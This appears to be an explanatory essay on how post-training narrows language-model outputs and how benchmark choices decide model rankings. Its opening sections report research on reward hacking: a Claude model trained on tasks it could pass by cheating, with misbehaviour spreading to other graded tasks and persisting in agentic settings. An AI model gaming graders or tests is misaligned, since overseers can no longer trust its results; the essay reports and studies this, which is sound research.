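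This result doesn't rule out that neutral votes sometimes carry values, because the model had only half a billion parameters, each copy saw few pairs, and the surveys included little data from Chile and Mexico. Models do pick up unrelated traits through other channels. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with an induced preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers picked up the preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores. In both cases the source is another model, whose quirks may be far more consistent than those of a few hundred people from the same country.

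### When training stays in its field

Some training changes much less than these cases suggest. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a Claude model on tasks it could pass by cheating, and its misbehaviour spread to other graded tasks but not to tests without a clear grader. Good behaviour was similarly limited in an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which a model had learned to misbehave by cheating on coding tasks. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it gave good answers in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

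Astral Codex Ten gives several possible reasons. Cheating on a test may not imply a bad character if it is seen as part of the exercise, just as writing insecure code for a security class doesn't. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait opening, takes no planning and appears everywhere, while a long plan to beat a grader appears only when there is a grader. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from rubric graders, which it can only flatter. On that view, people asking ordinary questions resemble rubric graders, so they get the subtler faults.

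The evidence is best for framing, because researchers have changed it while holding the behaviour fixed. The security-class control did this, and so did Anthropic, which found that describing cheating as acceptable during training stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a third case, in which researchers trained two identical models on the same preferences about cheese. One was first trained on documents that attributed those preferences to pro-American values, and it moved towards pro-American positions on policy. The other, whose documents attributed them to affordability, came to favour accessible art and fashion.

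The evidence for reflexes is weaker, since it rests largely on one person's everyday use of two models. But reflexes help explain the goblins, which framing doesn't easily explain. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* proposes that the outcome depends on how easily a model can tell its training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal machinery. The Nerdy prompt was easy to tell apart from an ordinary one, yet the goblins spread beyond it. A word is very easy to reuse, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any other reward discouraged reusing this one.

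Training therefore seems most likely to spread to other settings when one general habit or character would produce all the reinforced answers, and least likely to spread when the prompt or earlier training supplies a reason for them that applies only in that setting. If so, rewarding C alongside an explanation that fevers are more dangerous in newborns should lead to fewer questions about bathtubs than rewarding questions in general. A developer could check this by counting clarifying questions in answers to insurance prompts throughout the medical training, much as OpenAI counted mentions of goblins with the Nerdy prompt switched off.

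## What is lost when one answer becomes the default

A base model might usually answer the fever question with A, B, C or D but occasionally recommend twice the safe dose of paracetamol. After training, it says "see a doctor today" (B) 96% of the time. It no longer recommends the overdose, which is purely a gain, but it also rarely gives A, C or D, although all three were acceptable. If a user writes that their doctor has already examined them and told them to rest, and asks only how to look after themselves, the model may still tell them to see a doctor.

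Training has removed a wrong answer, narrowed the range of good ones and made the model harder to steer. The first two changes both make the answers less varied, so measuring variety can't separate them, and it doesn't detect the third.

### Variety lost at each stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured variety as the average distance between pairs of embeddings, so 16 rewordings of the same answer would score close to zero.

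All the versions were trained from one base model with 7 billion parameters. The Think version went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct version went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

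| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

No single training method explains the loss of variety. DPO reduced variety far more in the Instruct version than in the Think version, probably because Think had little left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues plausibly attribute Think's large early loss to learning from only two teachers, but comparing the two versions doesn't isolate that effect, because the developers built Instruct's SFT version on top of Think's. Instruct's 38% loss after SFT is what remained once broader examples had restored some variety. Both versions finished with about a third of the base model's variety, so the broader data mostly changed when the loss happened.

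The loss is easy to miss because the wording became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The meaning score, which is based on embeddings, also misses some differences, because texts with similar embeddings can take opposite positions. On prompts from PRISM, the collection of real conversations, Think lost 78% of its variety by this measure, yet in a separate test its answers still tended to contradict one another.

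### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the variety behind RL-Zero's 93% consisted of wrong answers. Its versions solved only 50–61% of school mathematics problems on a single try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, to separate the loss of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. In an invented example, variety falls from 0.40 to 0.20 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.18 among correct ones. The fall among correct answers is 0.12 out of a total of 0.20, so 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and the rest comes from removing errors.

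The share of the loss that came from narrowing among correct answers varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval (a test of instruction following), 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. The programming figures may be too low, since sentence embeddings capture program structure poorly.

Narrowing makes a majority vote over several answers less useful, because near-identical answers tend to share the same mistake, which voting then can't correct. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero version and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero version's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

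In story writing, where there is no correct answer, Think and Instruct produced 63% less variety than the base model, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety and won about half its comparisons. The judge read only one story from each model at a time, so the comparisons did not measure how similar a model's stories were to each other. If thirty pupils in a class each ask for a bedtime story, each pupil gets a better story, but all thirty stories are similar.

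This doesn't show that good stories require less variety, because RL-Zero had no reward for writing well and the study included no model trained for both quality and variety.

### Too little variety, or too much

SFT doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the match rate for two answers from a model with the rate for two answers from people. If 40% of doctors would give answer A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, two doctors would agree 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). If a model gives B 96% of the time, two of its answers match about 92% of the time, 3.1 times the doctors' rate. If another model gives each answer a quarter of the time, two of its answers match 25% of the time, 0.83 times the doctors' rate. By this standard the second model is too varied, even though every answer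 is acceptable.

They also prove a limit on the mismatch:

|model's match rate − people's match rate| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

If the divergence is 0.01, the two rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore give answers about as varied as those examples. This fits the Think result, since examples from two similar teachers vary little.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistant models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of real respondents. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of model to human match rate was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on small datasets could widen the gap, though. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but early fine-tuning raised its match rate to 2.22 times the human rate on one survey before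 the ratio fell again.

Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions to programming problems than human programmers did, with ratios as low as 0.74, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level, so stopping it early could leave a model more or less varied than the programmers. Some of Qwen's extra variety was probably error, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

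A ratio of 1 also doesn't measure which answers are common. A model that gave answer D 40% of the time and answer A 10% of the time would match the doctors' rate.

### Whether another company's model helps

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that someone who dislikes one chatbot's default answer may get a similar one from a competitor's. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical embeddings. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

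It is hard to say whether 0.71 is high. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but nearly all of those pairs respond to different requests. Answers A and B would score far above that range because both mention fevers and doctors. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The answers from the least similar pairs of models were thus about as similar as answers that express different ideas typically are.

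Some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8.

They also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people today would give that answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

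Post-training may not be the reason for the similarity. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, and they didn't separate the effects of these from those of preference training.

### When the model stops giving the other answer on request

A narrow default matters less if a user can get a different answer by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training that shifts the default also makes a model worse at giving a different answer on request. They used 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The options represent opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism.

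The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to choose each side of each dimension, then tested each copy on dilemmas it hadn't seen. In the steering test, they described a view in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. In the recognition test, they asked it which option expressed the view. A model passed either test on a dilemma only if it got both views right. They also removed the options and had another model rate the free-text answers from 1 to 7.

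The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column follows a short repair, in which they trained the model only on recognition questions.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both views | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default position (4 neutral, 7 trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
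| Free text: follows instructions (7 fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The effect spread beyond the training questions. Training included no dilemmas about work or family, but on those topics the model chose the trained side 99% of the time and followed both instructions only 1% of the time. The model's default in free-text answers also moved most of the way to the trained side, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

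The fall to 0.9% exaggerates what the model lost. It had been trained more than a thousand times to choose one side's option, and a model that always chooses that option automatically fails both tests. Choosing at random would pass the recognition test 25% of the time, so a score of 11% suggests a fixed habit more than ignorance. When the model had to argue for the untrained side in its own words, its score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which was still on the requested side of neutral. The model was also repaired quickly, which suggests that it had kept most of the ability.

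The repair may partly have taught the model to read a particular kind of prompt, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. About 13% of the repaired models' free-text answers were unusable, and the share was 79% in one of the twelve copies.

Dierking and colleagues conclude that recognising a view and being able to adopt it are closely linked. Their results on US political survey questions fit this conclusion less well, because one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while the share of questions on which the model followed both instructions fell from 46% to 31%.

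RLHF and DPO produced the same kinds of damage. With RLHF, the model chose the trained side 52% of the time at a β of 0.2 (the paper gives the inverse, 5) and 92% of the time at 0.001. At the lower β, it still chose the majority's side 93% of the time when the preferred answer was reversed on a quarter of the training questions, and 70% of the time when it was reversed on 45%. With a quarter reversed, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. With 45% reversed, they did little better than chance, but most still leaned slightly towards the majority's side, and a low β can amplify a slight lean.

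These experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but a real assistant learns from many kinds of request, so how often ordinary post-training does the same is an open question. In the survey of attitudes to financial risk, the Llama and Qwen assistants were easier to steer than their base models, but Dierking and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and others that found the reverse across a broad set of tasks.

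### The case for a narrow default

Most people who ask about a fever want one piece of advice, not a model that says to rest when asked in the morning and to see a doctor when asked in the evening, though nothing has changed. A hospital can also check one usual answer much more thoroughly than four that appear at random. Sometimes a narrower range of answers is just a better one, as it mostly was on HumanEval, and favouring the majority can filter out raters' mistakes.

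Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when the model lacks context, provided the model drops it once the context is clear. For example, a model may suggest a recipe with meat, but should switch to a vegan one when it learns that the user is vegan.

Vegans can get a suitable answer because they know to mention their diet, but the parent of a newborn who is told to rest and wait may not realise that the advice assumed an adult. A shared default also gives everyone the same mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer, because the models kept repeating the same misconception.

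Training a model to favor one answer is therefore easiest to justify when that answer is like C, which can safely be the first reply to almost everyone. The model must still be able to switch to A or B once the user has answered.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers and a probability for each. A model that tells the same coffee joke every time does so because that joke is by far its most likely reply when asked for one. If asked for five jokes, however, it will most likely list different ones. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities, so the user still sees a single answer.

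The table gives their variety scores, averaged over models, where 100 is the maximum.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of asking for one answer. Much of that gain came from asking for a list, especially with jokes, where the probabilities added less than four points. People who compared pairs of jokes also saw much more variety when the model gave five jokes with probabilities than when it gave one at a time (3.01 against 1.83 on a four-point scale), but lists without probabilities scored almost as high (2.93). The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

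These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that the loss can't be repaired without further training. They base this on an experiment that switched off the Think model's written reasoning. Variety barely changed on almost every task, and accuracy fell, sharply on the harder ones. The experiment rules out switching off reasoning as a remedy, but they didn't test others, such as asking for lists.

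An earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* made a similar argument, citing the failure of min-p, the sampling method meant to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others, and that min-p's own human evaluations hadn't shown that it adds variety. In the later version, Jiang and colleagues treat inference-time methods as an important part of the solution, alongside changes to training.

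Prompting can restore some of the variety lost in preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested poems on a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO. Asking for one poem at a time gave 23.8% of the base model's variety, and asking for five poems with their probabilities gave 66.8%. The recovery is large, but the comparison favors the list prompt because the model avoids repeating itself within a list, while the base model's poems were sampled separately.

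Rewording a request for one answer does less to increase the variety of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the answers spread out much further in the embedding space. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

So prompting can help, at least for creative writing, although none of these prompts restored everything that was lost. It also works only if the model still responds to the request. After Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training, explicit instructions almost never changed the multiple-choice answer to the untrained side, and fixing this took more training.

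### Changing what training rewards

Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for changing the training. Slocum and colleagues trained a small Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Both DPO examples they print feature a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4 the characters varied more, but one story turned into fragments of code and non-words. They also tried changing the training, giving the term that spreads out probability twice the weight of the term that keeps the model near the reference. This also produced new characters, with much less damage to the prose.

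Weakening the KL penalty can improve coverage, but according to *SAGE* (2026), it often makes training unstable and can lead to reward hacking or lower single-try accuracy.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, leaves the penalty alone and changes the rewards. It picks a good answer that the reference model finds likely as an anchor and gives rarer good answers a bonus. If the good answers start with equal rewards, the bonus that makes them equally likely at the optimum is

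bonus = β × ln(reference probability of the anchor / reference probability of the answer)

With A as the anchor and β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.03 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.14 for D. Each of the four answers then has a probability of 25%. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

The method needs a reliable way to tell which answers are good, because if it mistook a rare bad answer for a good one, it would promote that answer just as strongly as a rare good one. An even split among good answers may also not be what anyone wants. If every good text became equally likely, the advice that can be worded in the most ways would appear most often, so a developer would first have to group texts that give the same advice.

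Stance-distribution matching lets the developer choose the mix. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from a target. If w is the weight of that penalty, then at the optimum

share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, where α = w / (w + β)

In the choice between A and B, a 60 to 40 vote and a β of 0.1 led the model to choose B 98% of the time. With a target of 60% for B, setting w equal to β lowers that to 89%, and setting w to nine times β lowers it to 68%. The relative probabilities of different replies recommending B stay the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still learn to give that advice well.

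One model judges which prompts raise the issue, and another places each answer on a scale between the two views. The penalty applies to the mix of answers across all those prompts. That suits the fever question, because a model could meet the target by telling adults to rest and parents of newborns to see a doctor. It could also meet the target by giving each group the other's advice, and only the ordinary reward would discourage that.

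The evidence so far comes from two small experiments on one model. In both, the model moved towards the rewarded side of one cultural dimension, while its mix of views on a second dimension moved closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a model trained this way stays steerable, and they leave open how a developer should choose the target.

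## How the choice of criterion decides which model is better

Suppose one chatbot answers every question about a fever with A (rest, and see a doctor if it lasts) and another always gives C (ask about age and other illness first). To decide which is better, a tester has to pick the tasks, including how many of the questions come from parents of newborns, define success, decide how heavily to penalize an error relative to giving no answer, and combine the fever score with scores on everything else. Each choice can change which chatbot comes out ahead, even if their answers stay the same.

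### Which tasks count

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, makes all four choices in its Intelligence Index, which developers often quote when they launch a model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine tests.

| Test | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | Task success, analysis and presentation, combined in one rating |
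| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks a guardrail |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 5% | Meeting every criterion in a rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (open-source code) | 15% | Tests and a rubric, or zero if any blocking check fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | Passing the tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | Passing the tests |
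| CritPt v2 (research physics) | 10% | The correct result |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond (hard exam questions) | 10% | The correct answer |

Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a test in 16 languages, but it reports them separately from its index, so a model could become much better at giving advice about fevers, or at giving it in Bengali, without raising its index score.

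The weights also make some tasks count far more than others. Each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science is worth about 0.21 index points, while each of the 657 in AutomationBench-AA is worth about 0.008, so one scientific task counts as much as 28 office tasks.

Changing the tests changes the scores even if the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, which came out in June 2026, and 50 on version 4.3. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka therefore records the date of each set of scores in *AA Intelligence Index*.

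### What counts as success

GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task and gives credit only when an answer meets all of them. This rule can reverse a ranking based on the average share of criteria met. Suppose each task has ten criteria, and one model always meets nine while another meets all ten on 80% of tasks and none on the rest. The first leads 90% to 80% on the average share, but the second leads 80% to zero when only complete answers count. Someone who checks every answer and can fill one gap would probably prefer the first model, while a business that wants as many finished documents as possible would prefer the second.

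Many professional tasks don't have a list of required facts, so OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations, has experts compare whole pieces of work. Professionals in each field saw a model's work and a human expert's work on the same task, without being told which was which, and picked the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first among seven models, and the professionals rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. It was especially strong on presentation, such as document formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. A client who reformats everything anyway might therefore get more from GPT-5.

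The professionals could sometimes guess which model they were reading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI also ran Claude through Claude's ordinary user interface to give it as many useful features as possible, so the comparison is partly between products rather than only between models.

The way ties are counted can also change which model ranks higher. If one model wins 40% of comparisons and ties 5%, while another wins 30% and ties 20%, the second leads by 50% to 45% when ties count as wins. The first leads by 42.5% to 40% when a tie counts as half a win.

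Newer versions of GDPval mostly use models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) kept the comparison with a human expert but had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pick the winner. When the researchers tested it alongside two other small models, each pair of judges gave the same verdict 72–77% of the time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on 220 tasks. It rates models relative to each other, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600, so the ratings don't measure the share of tasks on which a model matches an expert.

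Automatic tests measure only part of what programmers want from software. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. The study used fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

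Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore expressed each model's approval rate as a percentage of the human rate. With this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower under the maintainers than under the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. On the 95 problems METR used, GPT-5 passed the tests 61 times and Claude Opus 4 60 times. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a maintainer has a reason to prefer Opus 4 even though the test scores are nearly equal.

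METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise its code after feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the complaints. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures are dated. Scores based on maintainers' judgments showed some sign of rising more slowly than test scores, but that depended on which models METR included.

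Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. When its maintainers looked at a small sample of failed fixes, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

FrontierCode 2.0 is closer to the maintainers' standard. It adds a rubric to the tests and is meant to grade whether a maintainer would accept the change, though a model does the judging.

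### What an error costs

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT model compares each reply with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the results for two of the company's small reasoning models. The last three rows show their scores under different penalties for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for no answer.

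| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 0.1 points | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. It gave 2 percentage points more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 percentage points more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score the same when a wrong answer loses 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. With any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. It could also have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing on the questions it left blank and getting one in 26 right.

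More generally, if an error costs m points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing beats silence when

p > m / (1 + m)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that could be right is worth making. OpenAI's example is guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a one in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

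Many well-known tests have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess. They want the scoring of the leading benchmarks changed, because adding a few tests for false answers would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

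When developers use the same scoring as a reward, it directly affects how often the model declines to answer. Suppose GRPO samples ten replies to a hard question, of which one is right, four are wrong and five decline to answer. If right answers earn a point and all other replies score 0, the average is 0.1, and training makes declining less likely in the same way as it does wrong answers. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the average is −0.3. Declining still scores 0, which is now above the average, so it becomes more likely.

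The incentive is clear, but the two-model comparison doesn't show how much of o4-mini's guessing came from it, because the models differ in many ways. OpenAI also writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a current test that penalises errors. In the autumn 2026 results, which predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It scores 54 against Fable 5.1's 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

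Judging from these figures, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrong, while Carbon answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore score higher if the penalty for each wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Carbon would score higher if it were more. Someone who checks every answer before using it might choose Fable 5.1, while someone who can't might prefer Carbon.

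The ranking of earlier models also depended on the criterion. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate and Claude models hallucinated least. In a later snapshot of the results, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy, at 57%, but its net score was 20, against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

"Hallucination rate" can mean two things. OpenAI uses it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis counts only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, and uses the term for the share of these that it answered wrongly. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong has a rate of 10% by OpenAI's definition and 100% by Artificial Analysis's. A model that gets 20% right, gets 40% wrong and declines the rest has rates of 40% and 50%. The first model is therefore better by OpenAI's definition and worse by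 Artificial Analysis's.

Under this kind of grading, answer C would probably count as "not attempted", because it asks a question instead of giving advice. If A is right for nine in ten people who ask and wrong for the tenth, the parent of a newborn, it scores 0.9 minus a tenth of the penalty for an error. C scores zero, so it wins only if the penalty is more than nine points. A penalty that large may be reasonable when the error is telling the parent of a sick newborn to wait. But a test that ends after one reply undervalues C, because it leaves out the better advice the model could give once it knew the child's age.

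OpenAI also proposes partial credit for expressing uncertainty, but current models may seldom word their answers in a way that would earn it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge was a sign of error, but not a reliable one. When a question left out something the model needed to know, only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

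### How to combine the scores

Testers who agree on the tasks, the definition of success and how heavily to penalize errors can still rank models differently. Suppose they give models X, Y and Z three tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Average with Test 2 doubled | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 62 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 0.42 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 61 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 0.42 |
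| Z | 50 | 70 | 65 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 0.50 |

X has the best simple average. Y wins if Test 2 counts double, though any weight above 1.55 times that of each other test is enough. Z wins in the last column, which sets the best model on each test to 1 and the worst to 0 before averaging. On that scale, Z's four-point lead over Y on Test 3 counts as much as X's 40-point lead over Z on Test 1.

Comparing the models in pairs and favoring the one that wins on more tests doesn't identify a best model. X beats Y on Tests 1 and 3, Y beats Z on Tests 1 and 2, and Z beats X on Tests 2 and 3, so each model loses to another by two tests to one.

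The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that voting rules face a general version of this problem. Suppose a rule has to turn any possible set of voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent overall ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can also meet three conditions:

- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, the result does too.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
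- No single voter always decides the result.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) groups the theorem with other trade-offs in which a designer has to give up at least one desirable property. If tests are the voters and models are the candidates, anyone who combines the tests' rankings of the models also has to give up at least one.

Rescaling violates the second condition. Z ranks above Y in the table, but if X's developer withdraws it, Y becomes the better of the two remaining models on Tests 1 and 2. Y's rescaled average is then 0.67 and Z's is 0.33, so Y ranks above Z even though neither model's test scores changed.

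*Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites work by Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, who describe a related trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. The more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to trivial changes. X, Y and Z are an extreme case, because each comes first, second and last once.

*Beyond Arrow* also cites a more encouraging result, the economist Amartya Sen's theorem on majority decisions. With an odd number of tests and no ties, majority preferences can't form a circle if every group of three models includes one that no test ranks last, or one that no test ranks first, or one that no test ranks in the middle. A model that is usually strong can therefore prevent a circle even when the tests disagree about the others.

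The analogy between tests and voters is limited because Arrow's theorem is about rankings, while test scores also measure how far apart models are. A simple average of scores meets versions of all three conditions, since the order of X and Y depends only on their own scores. But averaging treats a point on one test as equal to a point on every other. Artificial Analysis therefore has to convert its AA-Briefcase ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons on the Elo scale used in chess. It subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000. On the usual Elo scale, a model that beats another 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead, which adds roughly half a point to its lead on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect.

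Unlike votes, test results also don't need to count equally, so an accountant can reasonably choose a model by its result on a test of tax work alone. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the company's November 2026 model is second on the Vals Index, another combined ranking, and first on that index's tests of legal research and tax work. For this accountant, the tax result matters more than the overall rank.

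The ranking of Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 depends on the benchmark. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index and Opus scored 59, but that Opus did better on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Someone who mainly wants code that a maintainer would accept has a reason to choose Opus despite its lower overall score.

### What each answer costs

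None of these scores include price. Neon was third on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Neon could therefore be the best choice for a company that buys a lot of routine programming.

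Cost per task is more informative than the price list, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Neon's tokens cost 25% less than Gemini 4 Carbon's, but its cost per task on the index was only about 17% lower.

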